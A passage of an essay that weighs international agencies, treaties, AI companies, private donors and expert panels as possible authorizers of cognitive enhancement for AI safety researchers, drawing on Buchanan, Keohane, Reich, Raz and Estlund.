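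Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler tests of legitimacy. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is better, but a weak democracy may join the WTO only because it can't afford to stay out, officials make many decisions that voters never see, and people outside the democracies have no part in that consent. Worldwide democracy would need a worldwide public that discussed common problems and broadly agreed on which ones to decide together, and they see no prospect of that in the foreseeable future.

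Their own standard has several conditions:

- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights must go on consenting. A few may refuse without making the institution illegitimate. One way to test consent would be to have governments renew the treaty periodically.
- The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, including physical security and freedom from slavery. Forcing researchers to have brain surgery would clearly fail. Licensing an emulation that had to work and could never quit might also fail, if the emulation is a person.
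- It must provide a benefit that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should do much better. An enhancement agency would have to improve on national licensing, and on leaving researchers as they are.
- Its conduct must match its stated procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane's example of failure is the United Nations program that let Iraq sell oil to pay for food, in which more than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. An agency that approved people for safety work and ignored their transfer to weapons laboratories would have the same defect.
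- It must give outsiders the information they need to judge it, and let them dispute its goals and whom it answers to. This depends on independent groups that can check the information and explain it to everyone else.

An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more fully it meets the standards of human rights, benefit and integrity, but none of these is an absolute requirement. An institution that lacked integrity might still deserve support if it protected basic rights and the alternatives were worse.

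Openness would be difficult for an enhancement agency. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic inspect it, so the buyer can reasonably assume the worst. They accept that secrecy is sometimes justified, and the agency might have good reasons to conceal a dangerous technique or a recipient's medical records. But even complete openness might not help if the recipients' work became too difficult for any outside expert to check.

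Buchanan and Keohane's standard is less demanding than the all-affected principle. They say in a note that, at least for now, an institution can be legitimate even if not everyone it affects takes part in evaluating it. They accept this because they expect institutions to improve as critics find faults and officials revise the rules, which is plausible for trade. But an agency that chose the wrong people for a powerful enhancement might have no chance to correct the mistake, so it would need to consult far more widely before its first decision than the standard requires.

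### An institute for spreading inventions

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane's *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2009) proposes a new institution and uses cognitive enhancement as one of its examples. It warns that people who have a powerful invention may dominate or exclude those who don't. If most people had enhancements that let them work together in a new and very productive way, those without them could not take part and would in effect become disabled. If only ten safety researchers were enhanced, nearly everyone would be unenhanced, so domination would be the greater worry.

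The Global Institute for Justice in Innovation would be a treaty organization that made useful inventions spread faster, mainly by threatening to weaken patents. It would keep a list of inventions that were spreading too slowly and privately warn their owners. If an owner did not improve matters, the institute would announce a formal process. It could then authorize particular countries to let other firms make the product without the owner's permission, for perhaps one to ten years. The institute would pay the owner a fair price, but less than a monopoly would have earned. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane expect the threat would usually be enough.

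An assembly would decide each case. One version has 32 members, eight each from industrialized countries, developing countries, nongovernmental organizations and firms that produce innovations. Immediate action would need a supermajority overall and a majority in three of the four groups. The public could comment beforehand, and a tribunal would hear appeals. Member states could leave the institute or decline to use an authorization.

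The institute as designed could not authorize first access, because it could set aside a patent but not permit an operation. Its main power is to end an exclusive position, and first access creates one. It would also act only where it had evidence that licensing would remove the obstacle to access. If an enhancement was rare because only three surgeons could perform it, licensing the patent to more firms would not help much. If its makers were holding it back because it was dangerous, more licenses could do harm. Spreading an enhancement quickly would also work against MIRI's safeguards.

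However, the institute could limit how long an advantage lasted. Outsiders might accept ten people getting an implant first if they knew that other manufacturers could make it five years later. This would help much less with emulation, because the advantage would come from having a particular mind and enough computers to run it. A compulsory license might cover a patented scanning method, but it should not entitle anyone to run copies of another person.

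Governments could more easily borrow the assembly and use it to authorize first access. Rich and poor countries would have equal numbers of seats, and no single group could approve a candidate alone. Governments would have to reconsider the seats for firms, however. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane include patent holders partly because the institute could take away some of their rights, but in a decision about first access the same firms might be selling the enhancement.

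### What existing international texts can do

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a committee of 18 experts on human genome editing in December 2018, shortly after He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Its members came from every WHO region. The committee's framework, published in WHO's *Human genome editing* (2021), has a short section on enhancement that does not say whether governments should allow it. The committee wanted an inclusive and open public debate first, and it listed questions for policymakers, such as how to define enhancement, what the penalties should be, and whether fairness in access to research and treatment should affect who can have enhancement.

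The committee also warned that enhanced people might change careers, and said possible misuse should be considered in decisions about enhancement. Its examples were athletes and fighters, but the warning applies equally to a safety researcher who takes a job building more powerful AI.

The committee also asked whether reversible edits should change how people judge enhancement. Epigenetic editing changes whether genes are active without altering the DNA sequence, and the committee described a recent tool that could switch off almost any gene in human cells, with a companion tool to switch it back on. An authorizer would prefer a treatment it could undo, but the committee cautioned that the effects on the body could outlast the edit. Reversing the edit also would not erase an AI design that the recipient had already produced.

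The WHO framework is not binding. It gives the committee's views, which are not necessarily WHO policy, and it creates no power to license clinics or close them. The Center for Genetics and Society's *WHO Asserts Leadership on Human Genome Editing* notes that WHO knows governments regulate in practice.

The main global text on brain implants and similar devices is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2025). UNESCO's 194 member states adopted it in November 2025, partly because one country's decisions about neurotechnology can easily affect others. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance on which governments can base national policy. The Recommendation's principles include freedom of thought, which UN News explains as people keeping control over their own minds and bodies. A researcher whose employer insisted on another upgrade could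 appeal to that principle, though only a national authority could enforce it.

The recommendation also addresses research organizations and private companies (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*), but it has no legal force. A brochure from UNESCO's national commissions defines human enhancement but does not authorize anyone to perform it. Even if the recommendation strongly opposed enhancement, governments could still allow it, because the recommendation is only advice.

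The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on human rights and biomedicine, binds the countries that ratify it. WHO counted 29 in 2021, and neither the United States nor China has joined. Article 13 forbids interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants, which rules out editing embryos to produce highly intelligent researchers. It also permits changes to anyone's genome only for prevention, diagnosis or therapy, so editing a healthy adult's genes to raise intelligence would violate it too. The article does not cover embryo selection, implants or emulation.

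The Oviedo Convention has no licensing office or inspectors. Each country has to put the convention's rules into national law and punish people who break them. The convention can therefore help stop some kinds of enhancement in some countries, but safety researchers could not use it to apply for enhancement.

### Treaties on superintelligence

It is unclear whether any proposed treaty on superintelligence, including MIRI's draft, covers human enhancement. Negotiators would have a reason to leave it out, because a treaty that took a side on enhancement could lose supporters while gaining little in the short run. On its If Anyone Builds It site, MIRI postpones the argument about enhancement until after a halt.

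A treaty halting the development of superintelligence would make the choice of enhanced researchers more important. If those researchers later claimed to have a safe design, the treaty's members would have to decide whether to let them build it. By then the researchers might be the only people who understood the design, and governments that had played no part in choosing them would have to trust their claim that it was safe.

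Negotiators could reduce this danger without settling whether enhancement is a good idea. They could require members to declare any program to enhance AI researchers, and agree not to lift the halt solely because the enhanced researchers advised it. They would also have to say whether the halt covered emulations. An emulation would be a person's mind in one sense and a very capable computer program in another, and a government that wanted an exception would emphasize the first sense.

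### Whether states would comply

International bodies that now only give advice could gain more power. The WTO has a system for settling disputes, and its members accept quite intrusive rules because they need membership to take part fully in world trade. Governments could give an enhancement agency similar powers.

The agency's permission would mean little if people could easily get enhancement without it. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane think an effective worldwide ban on a technology is unlikely in the foreseeable future, because many governments lack the capacity to enforce one and research moves to places with looser rules. The agency might therefore approve ten carefully chosen researchers while a less careful group went ahead elsewhere. It would have more influence if a treaty had already halted frontier AI, because the treaty's members could bar anyone enhanced without approval from working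 on superintelligence. They would still have to find out who had been enhanced.

Powerful states might sign up and then do as they liked. In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in which rich countries promised to try to give 0.7 percent of their national product in aid by the middle of the decade. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane report that 37 years later only five small European countries exceeded that target, and the United States gave 0.16 percent. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund was less strict with borrowers that had rich and powerful patrons. An enhancement agency could come under the same pressure over candidates its largest members favored.

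Buchanan and Keohane answer that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from powerful states dominating those institutions. This is a good answer if the alternative is a secret American or Chinese program, in which Peru would have no say. It is less reassuring if the agency would approve whatever the United States and China had already decided. Peru would then gain little, and the program would appear to have the whole world's agreement.

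Agreement can also be very slow. WHO's committee took two years to produce non-binding advice, and a treaty with enforcement powers would probably take longer. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane would keep their assembly small for this reason. They say the 14-member body that runs the fund for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, has worked much better than the climate negotiations open to every country. But a small assembly gives fewer people a direct voice, and providing that voice was the main reason for going to an international body. With embryo enhancement, governments would have about twenty years to settle what the enhanced people could work on, but they would still need to agree before the first pregnancy on whether anyone should be enhanced at all.

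Even a treaty that every government signed would leave many people without a say, because a delegate from a dictatorship could vote to enhance ten researchers without consulting anyone who lived there. Counting only the votes of democracies would make the decision more respectable, but people living in dictatorships would still have no say in it.

Buchanan and Keohane rely partly on NGOs and other independent critics to bring in interests that governments neglect. The proposed innovation institute would go further by giving eight seats to NGOs such as Oxfam that have long served disadvantaged people and are independent of governments and companies. This makes sense for medicines, since an aid group can find out whether patients are getting them. It is much harder to know what billions of people want done about superintelligence, and an NGO that campaigns on AI would bring strong views of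 its own. A global citizens' assembly might represent ordinary people better, but it would still need governments to act on its advice.

These are serious faults, but foreigners have even less say in a national program. An international agency could truthfully claim that many governments had agreed to its terms and that critics in many countries had been able to challenge them, but not that everyone affected had consented. It would also have a weak case for telling people living under a dictatorship that their government had agreed for them.

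## AI developers and funders as private authorizers

A treaty on enhancement could take years to negotiate, but an AI company could offer its own safety researchers an implant as soon as a surgeon was available. A rich donor could pay for the same operation without being the researchers' employer. Neither could make an illegal procedure legal, but where the law allowed the procedure or didn't cover it, whoever supplied the job or the money would largely decide who went first. No company or donor is known to have proposed this for safety researchers. The best evidence about how they might behave comes from their current investments, AI companies' promises about their products, and a 1970s dispute over who had to follow the rules for genetic engineering.

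### What an AI company could do well

Companies that develop advanced AI employ many of the people who might be enhanced. Their managers see these researchers work every day and know which safety problems are delaying progress. A company could also test whether an enhancement helped by giving enhanced and unenhanced researchers the same model with a hidden flaw and seeing who found it.

Another advantage is that a company can act quickly, since its board can approve a program in one meeting. The company would also have unusually direct power over the recipients, who need its models and computers to do their work. If a recipient began to behave strangely, the company could cut off her access within minutes, long before a regulator could arrange a hearing. It could pause an emulation running on its own machines just as fast.

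Much of that control would end when an employee left. She would take her new abilities with her, perhaps to a competitor. California, where several leading developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining competitors.

The company's judgment of researchers would also reflect its own approach to safety. Managers would favor people who had helped get its models ready for release. MIRI, which wants these companies to stop AI development, would say they had picked the wrong people for the wrong task. Even if MIRI is wrong, an enhanced researcher's most valuable discovery might be that her employer's plan for safe AI will not work, and the employer has little reason to choose the person most likely to discover this.

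### Company heads with a stake in enhancement

The heads of at least two AI developers have ties to companies that might one day sell enhancements. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. The first person to receive its implant, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor with his mind, as Vance reports in *The Merge*, and Musk thinks humans and machines will eventually become one. For now the company is trying to restore some independence to people with paralysis. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) values Neuralink at $9 billion and says a handful of patients have received its device, whose threads go into the brain.

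Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded a competitor called Merge Labs and sits on its board. Merge announced itself in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. It hopes to avoid putting implants into brain tissue by using molecules to connect with neurons and ultrasound to carry the signals. OpenAI will also help it build AI models for scientific research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*, the size of OpenAI's investment is unknown.

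Altman also has a personal stake in embryo editing. He and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, are backing Preventive, the San Francisco startup that has looked at working in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article on Bibaleze.si that relays reports from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Independent*. Mulherin reportedly led the investment and told the *Independent* he was interested in research that helps people avoid disease. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is another backer. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company has no current plans to implant an edited embryo.

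None of this shows that anyone intends to enhance a safety team. Merge says it is thinking in decades rather than years and wants its products to be accessible to anyone, which is nearly the opposite of giving a chosen few first access. Preventive's stated aim is medical.

The ties would matter if one of these technologies began to improve people's thinking. If Merge were selling such a device, Altman would be helping to govern Merge while running OpenAI, which would own part of Merge and employ some of the device's most likely early users. He might still decide well who should have it, but outsiders would struggle to judge how much OpenAI stood to gain without knowing the size of its stake.

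OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) calls brain interfaces a natural way "for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI." This raises a problem specific to safety research. If a device made a researcher cleverer by connecting her to her employer's AI, she would be relying on that AI to help her judge whether it was safe. A subtle fault in the model might then also affect her ability to check it.

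### Saying no to an employer

Suppose an AI developer that owned part of an implant company offered the implant to its safety researchers and promised that nobody would suffer for declining. Even a sincere promise might not protect them much. If the implant worked, colleagues who accepted it would find more flaws and get the more interesting projects, and those who declined would fall behind even if nobody punished them. Leaving could be expensive for a researcher with unvested shares. It might also mean giving up the subject, because only a few companies have the most advanced models to study.

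If a researcher agreed to enhancement, her employer would get a more productive researcher, data from her brain, and a demonstration that could raise the value of its investment. The employer would therefore have reasons to describe the risks optimistically, and she would probably get most of her information about them from the company or its business partner. An independent review board might correct that description, but a private program that no agency regulated might not have one.

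Test pilots and commercial divers, however, are well paid to take risks from which their employers profit, and few people would call their consent worthless. AI safety researchers also tend to have more savings and more job offers than most workers. The comparison with pilots and divers works fairly well for the operation but not for what follows, because a researcher who quits cannot leave the equipment behind as a diver can. The device in her head may still need repairs, new software and eventually removal. If the company provided those only to its staff, she would lose them by quitting. An emulation of her could not leave at all unless its operator let it.

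A company could make its employees' consent considerably more genuine. An outside doctor could make the offer and not tell managers who declined, although managers would soon notice who had accepted a device that made people much cleverer. The company could also pay in advance for lifelong care and removal, even for recipients who left to work for a competitor. With these protections, an employee's consent might be good enough for a modest, removable device, but it would still cover only the risk to the employee.

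### Promises that a company can withdraw

Everyone else would have to rely on the company's assurances about whom it had enhanced and what those people were doing. AI developers have a mixed recent record with such assurances about their models. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

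Anthropic had an understandable reason, since a company that stops alone may just let a less careful one get ahead. But a company could use the same reasoning to break a promise to wait for public approval of enhancement. If it heard that a rival had already enhanced its researchers, it might conclude that keeping the promise would be irresponsible.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators with real access would be much better than a promise, because they could talk to staff and look at records before anything went wrong. If a company expanded their job to include enhancement, they could check how it had chosen the recipients and whether anyone had felt pressured to agree. But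 they would work on terms the company had accepted, and could not stop a program by themselves.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's report describes it as legally unenforceable. Breaking the accord could embarrass a company, but someone injured as a result could not use it to win a case.

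Some company heads have acknowledged that they lack a mandate. In November 2025, an interviewer on CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, and he answered, "No one." He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making decisions about AI, and gave this as a reason for regulation. Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that if he weren't involved in OpenAI, he would want to know why the people running it got to decide what happened to him. He said OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a governing board, but ten years later it has no such board.

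Both men were talking about AI in general, but their remarks apply at least as well to a company that chose which people to make more intelligent. They deserve credit for admitting the problem, but admitting it doesn't give them the authority they say they lack. It also makes it harder for them to claim later that the public had left the matter to them.

### What a donor could do well

Altman and Mulherin fund Preventive as investors. Unlike an investor, who hopes for a profit, a donor may have nothing financial to gain from the choice of recipients. MIRI's appeal for help on If Anyone Builds It invites people to give money for research or to invest in commercial ventures. A donor who owned no shares in the technology and did not want the enhancement personally would have a better claim to be impartial than an AI company would.

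Donors can also support work that governments neglect. No government is known to be paying for enhancement as a route to safe AI. Companies have little reason to develop a method whose first beneficiaries would not start work until the 2040s. A donor can wait that long and doesn't face elections. Private donors paid for much of the early research on AI safety for similar reasons, when few governments were interested in it.

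A careful donor might also protect research participants whom the law doesn't cover. The federal rule on human subjects does not apply to every privately funded experiment, so a grant agreement could be the only document requiring an independent ethics review, years of follow-up, and medical care if something went wrong. Harrington says that Preventive will publish its results, good or bad, before it considers clinical trials. A donor could make keeping that promise a condition of a grant and withhold the next payment if the results didn't appear.

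Grant conditions can also apply abroad. Fredrickson recalls in his history of Asilomar that the National Institutes of Health supported laboratories in Europe in the decades after the Second World War, including those of François Jacob and Jacques Monod in Paris. A clinic in Honduras that wanted an American donor's money could agree to terms that no American agency could impose there.

### Control through grants

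The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, released in June 1976, are the best-known example of a funder governing a dangerous field. NIH could put conditions on its own funding without a new law, and scientists complied partly out of professional duty and partly for fear of losing their grants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The threat was serious because NIH was the main funder of the work.

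Scientists disagreed about whether a funder should regulate the research it pays for. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought an agency that paid for most of the research could not also regulate it without an irreconcilable conflict of interest. Watson, Baltimore and Cohen had asked NIH to write guidelines so that laboratories across the country would follow one predictable standard. Chargaff's objection applies to any donor who pays for enhancement, because a donor who has spent years and millions of dollars on a method will find it hard to conclude that nobody should use it. But a funder can also refuse to fund a method before anyone has been harmed, which is easier than punishing people afterward.

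A presidential memorandum, Ford (1976), explained that the government would use the guidelines to govern research in NIH's own laboratories and in those of its grantees and contractors. This left out companies that funded their own research, which had not agreed to follow the guidelines. Industry was already interested in the field, and Merck, General Electric and the drug company G.D. Searle had each sent a scientist to Asilomar.

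On July 22, 1976, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy wrote to President Ford about the guidelines for genetic research. According to a White House staff memorandum filed with Connor (1976), *Guidelines for Conducting Genetic Research*, they congratulated the administration but were concerned that the guidelines bound only federally funded research, not other work in the United States or abroad. They urged Ford to explore every possible way of getting the whole research community to comply. In a note to Fredrickson the same day, Kennedy (1976) praised NIH for involving knowledgeable people from outside science and medicine, and offered any action needed from his health subcommittee.

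Ford shared the senators' concern, and his administration set up a committee of federal agencies chaired by Fredrickson. Its lawyers examined the laws on workplace safety, toxic substances, hazardous cargo and communicable disease. Fredrickson (1977) told the Senate in his *Summary Statement* that they found no law or combination of laws that clearly covered all the research. He explained more fully in the House hearing on *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977) that a broad reading of existing law might have covered most of the work, but anyone it restricted would probably have challenged it in court.

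The committee therefore asked for a new law under which the government would register every project and license every facility, with each facility responsible for the people who worked there. The law would also cover any "production or use" of recombinant DNA, so that nobody could escape it by arguing about where research ended and manufacturing began. A law on enhancement would need similar wording, because a company could otherwise say that it was equipping its staff rather than experimenting on them. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, and none became law.

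Accounts differ on how much the gap mattered. The National Library of Medicine says that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their powers to make the few private laboratories in the field comply. This is hard to reconcile with the legal advice Fredrickson described in 1977, unless those agencies relied on influence over companies that needed their approval for other things. The senators were right that the government's authority had a gap, but the drug makers' trade association had adopted the guidelines as its standard by March 1977, and Grace found that companies generally followed them.

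The drug companies' compliance is only limited evidence that AI companies would accept restrictions on enhancement. The drug companies' academic competitors had already accepted the same safety precautions, and Congress was threatening the companies with something stricter. An AI company that agreed not to enhance its researchers would give up a possible advantage over every competitor. It would also be much less dependent on any one funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round for enhancement projects has at most $4 million, whereas Merge raised more than sixty times that from investors before it had a product. If a private donor attached strict conditions to a grant, the applicant might just seek funding elsewhere.

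Money also gives a funder little control once the recipient has spent it. NIH could threaten a laboratory because the laboratory would need another grant next year. The recipient of a permanent enhancement might never need the donor again, and could perhaps earn or raise far more than the donor gave.

NIH also had authority that a private foundation lacks. Its director answered to a cabinet secretary and testified before Congress. The committee that advised on the guidelines met in public, and NIH published its transcripts. In 1978 the secretary of health, Joseph Califano, asked for the committee to include laypeople, with one of them as chairman. Fredrickson worried that they could not fully assess the technology, but he came to support the change when he saw that it eased the political conflict. NIH's ordinary grants also depended on the judgment of other scientists. A private donor can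 fund the people he likes without any of these checks.

Private funders do not have to say who they are. Benson-Tilsen told Undark that one aim of the 2025 meeting at Lighthaven was to get investors talking to companies. Attendees could use what they learned but could not reveal who had spoken or taken part. Many private meetings have this rule, which can help people speak honestly. But if donors and companies agreed at such a meeting on who would get an enhancement, outsiders would not know whom to hold responsible.

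### Philanthropy as a form of power

Political theorists have long argued that large gifts deserve suspicion as well as gratitude. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich treats big philanthropy as an exercise of power, in which a rich person directs private wealth toward a public purpose he chooses. A foundation with its own endowment has no customers who can abandon it or voters who can remove it. In the United States it may last forever, and tax relief means that other citizens bear part of the cost of the donor's preferences. If a donor used a tax-exempt foundation to enhance ten researchers, the public would help pay for a choice it had no part in.

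Reich describes how John D. Rockefeller's advisers asked Congress in 1910 to charter a foundation. When they met strong opposition, they offered to limit its size and to let a group of public officials and university presidents veto new trustees. Congress never passed the bill, and New York chartered the foundation in 1913 without those limits. A donor who wanted to fund enhancement today could make a similar offer but would not be obliged to.

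Reich thinks foundations can justify their privileges in a democracy by paying for long-term experiments that governments and companies avoid. If an experiment works, the public can decide whether to adopt it more widely. This is an attractive defense of a trial preschool or a new way of treating malaria. It would also cover much of the early work on enhancement, such as testing gene editors in cells.

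Reich's account fits the first enhanced researchers badly. He describes a small experiment, with the important decision coming later, when the public chooses whether to extend it. But the first few recipients of enhancement might matter most, in which case the public would be choosing too late.

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that the relationships philanthropy creates can undermine equality between citizens, even when the giving does good and everyone accepts it willingly. Donors may gain influence over matters that citizens ought to settle together. They may also treat recipients paternalistically, putting their own judgment about recipients' lives in place of the recipients' own.

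A donor who paid for an enhancement and chose who got it could influence both the conclusions those researchers reached and the wider debate about AI risk. Suppose he picked ten researchers who shared his view of AI, paid for the continuing care of their implants, and supported their laboratory. Even if he never gave them an order, they would know what he thought and how much they depended on him, and could easily avoid conclusions he would dislike. His theory of AI risk would also gain ten unusually capable advocates.

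Generosity would not solve this problem. Saunders-Hastings's argument suggests that the control a donor keeps may matter more than the size of the gift. A donor who gave $100 million for brain implant safety research and had no further say would have less power over other people than one who spent $5 million on ten operations and chose every patient.

### Whether paying amounts to ruling

Donors can reply that paying for research is not ruling anyone. They can't pass laws or send anybody to prison. Researchers are free to refuse their money, and other donors are free to support different people. Rich people already pay for scholarships, professorships and laboratories, which also give advantages to people they prefer. If every gift that might change the world needed the public's approval, unpopular ideas would depend entirely on governments for support.

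This is a good reply for most of what donors now do in the field. A grant to study how genes affect the brain, test electrodes in animals, or work out how people should use enhancement leaves later decisions open, because other scientists can criticize the results and regulators can still forbid their use. The scholarship comparison also holds for a mild enhancement, since a slightly better memory would give someone less of an advantage than a place at a famous university does.

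A donor's claim that enhancing ten volunteer researchers is a private arrangement begins to fail when other people cannot refuse what he is paying for. The researchers can turn him down, but the people who would have to live with the AI they helped to build cannot. If he justifies the program by the danger to the whole world, he can't call it a private arrangement, and he faces the same difficulty as a national government that gives that justification.

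A donor's freedom to give protects other people only while they have other options. If one donor paid for the only clinic able to perform the procedure, his preferences about candidates would work much like a licensing rule, but without published criteria or a way to appeal. Another rich donor might eventually open a second clinic, which would help researchers the first had rejected but not people who objected to both programs.

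Paying also looks more like governing when the donor uses his money to get around a public decision. If Congress refused to allow a procedure and he moved the whole project to a country where he could buy cooperation, he would be doing more than filling a gap the government had left. Congress may have been foolish to refuse, and he could say so and pay for a campaign to change the law. But he would have no better claim to overrule Congress than other citizens, most of whom could not afford to try.

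## Whether expertise can stand in for a public mandate

A donor, an AI company and a committee of safety researchers share a weakness as authorizers because nobody appointed them to act for everyone else. Each could respond that the choice of whom to enhance is difficult and that the people who understand it should make it. An elected government needs that argument less because it can point to its voters, and a treaty body can point to its member states. The cases for the five authorizers therefore differ first on whether knowing more gives anyone a right to decide. The philosophers Joseph Raz and David Estlund have given nearly opposite answers to that question, though neither was writing about enhancement.

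### Raz and authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify people in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception," is that an authority earns obedience by being useful to the people who obey it.

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) sets out Raz's two conditions for legitimate authority. First, people must act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Second, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. Raz adds that meeting both conditions is not always enough.

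Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member wants the club to run well, and the board knows more about running a marina, so she does better by obeying than by setting her own policy. If she hardly cares about slides, she loses little by leaving the decision to the board. Once the board has weighed the arguments, its rule replaces them, and she shouldn't reopen the question every time she brings a slide.

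A panel of safety researchers could make a similar claim. Nearly everyone has a reason to avoid being killed by an AI, and very few people can tell a promising alignment researcher from one who only sounds convincing. If the panel chose better than anyone else would, accepting its choice would serve people's interest in survival. This argument doesn't require a vote. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that Raz's account can't convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from, but a defender of the panel may not mind that.

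The panel's claim is still weaker than the yacht club's. Raz's conditions apply to one matter at a time, so a panel's skill at spotting research talent would not give it authority over how much risk other people should bear. His second condition is also much harder for the panel to meet, because many people would rather have a say in who holds great power over them than leave the choice to someone who might choose slightly better. Placani thinks there may be no common scale for comparing the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for oneself.

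Her main objection is that Raz's view requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and she doubts that they often can. A yacht club's members can at least look around the marina to see how well the club is run. A panel choosing people to align the first superintelligence would have no track record for people to inspect, and by the time it had one, the choice might be impossible to undo.

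Different people would also have reason to trust different panels. *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens of a society with many outlooks normally either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones. In AI safety, for example, someone who finds MIRI convincing might sensibly defer to researchers MIRI respects, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated would trust other experts, and neither panel would have authority over both people.

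### Estlund and the expert who wants to be boss

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what should be done. But he denies that this gives those people any right to rule, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the mistaken inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

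Estlund points out that even in medicine, where most people want surgeons to make surgical decisions, a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent. The doctor's skill is a good reason to give that consent. A surgeon who correctly diagnosed a stranger on a bus could not operate on him without his consent. People outside an enhancement program would be in the stranger's position, because they would not have consented to it.

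Estlund uses religion to argue that knowing the truth is not enough to justify authority. If the people who know the truth should rule, then believers in the true religion should rule even over people who sincerely doubt it. Most people reject that conclusion, including many who think their own religion is true. Estlund therefore proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. He excludes crazy and vicious points of view and doesn't settle which others to exclude, but a point of view can be mistaken and still qualify.

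A researchers' panel fails this test even if it is right about AI. An engineer in Lagos may think that talk of extinction is overblown, and a bishop may think that nobody should redesign a human mind. Even if both are wrong, they can doubt that the panel knows best without being crazy or vicious.

Estlund gives a further reason for doubt in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an online exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. Educated people may share a trait that distorts their moral judgment more than their education improves it. Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion in his research, but Estlund replied that there could be factors nobody had yet thought of. Safety researchers may share such a trait, since people often enter the field because they already believe AI is very dangerous. Their agreement on that point is therefore weaker evidence than if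 they had joined for another reason.

In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan says that "because I know best," if accurate, is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us." He also suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right in order to defend it. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund grants that majorities boss people too and says he never meant to rule out legitimate bosses altogether.

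Estlund argues that a democratic decision has authority because it comes from the most accurate procedure that all qualified people could accept. He does not base that authority on numbers, or even on fairness. A coin toss between two policies would be fair, since nobody could influence it, but people would not accept laws made that way because they want a procedure that tends to get things right. His model is the criminal jury. A verdict binds people, within limits, even when it is wrong, because a trial with evidence and cross-examination is a reasonably good way of finding out who is guilty. If jurors decided at random, a vigilante would have little reason to respect the result. A panel of experts might be more accurate than a democratic procedure, but not all qualified people could accept its rule.

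That test may be too strict. A sensible person could doubt that voters know enough to judge plans for superintelligence, so if every sensible doubt defeats a claim to authority, the test also undermines elections. It may also fail to rule out some forms of expert authority. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's objection does not block every case for rule by the knowledgeable, and that he overlooks some plausible versions. A panel that could only veto candidates, for instance, would claim much less authority than one that could approve them.

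Even so, Estlund's argument is more convincing when the panel is self-appointed. The researchers' expertise is real but unproven on the task that matters, and the people who would bear the risk disagree about whom to believe. Raz's theory supports the panel only if those people can tell that following the panel would help them. At present they can't, so his theory gives the researchers little more support than Estlund's does.

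### Which parts of the choice are technical

Experts can have authority over beliefs without having authority over actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a doctor's diagnosis, which gives the patient a reason to believe something, from a directive, which gives a person a reason to act. A panel that called one candidate the best at finding flaws in alignment plans would be offering a diagnosis. If it added that she must therefore have the implant and that everyone else must accept the risk, it would be issuing a directive.

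The choice of whom to enhance contains several questions, and expertise counts for much more in some than in others:

- Doctors and neuroscientists are the right people to estimate how often an operation causes injury and whether it improves thinking. The public can ask for the data, but would mostly have to rely on other specialists to check it.
- Safety researchers are best placed to say whose work is good, though their values affect what they count as good work.
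- Colleagues know most about a candidate's honesty and ambition, but outsiders can weigh what they report. Jurors and voters judge character regularly, with mixed success.
- Nobody has an established method for estimating how likely a catastrophe is with or without enhanced researchers. It is a factual question on which the experts themselves disagree.
- How much danger other people should bear, and whether a few individuals should have so much power, are not questions about brains or computers. Technical training gives nobody a special right to answer them.

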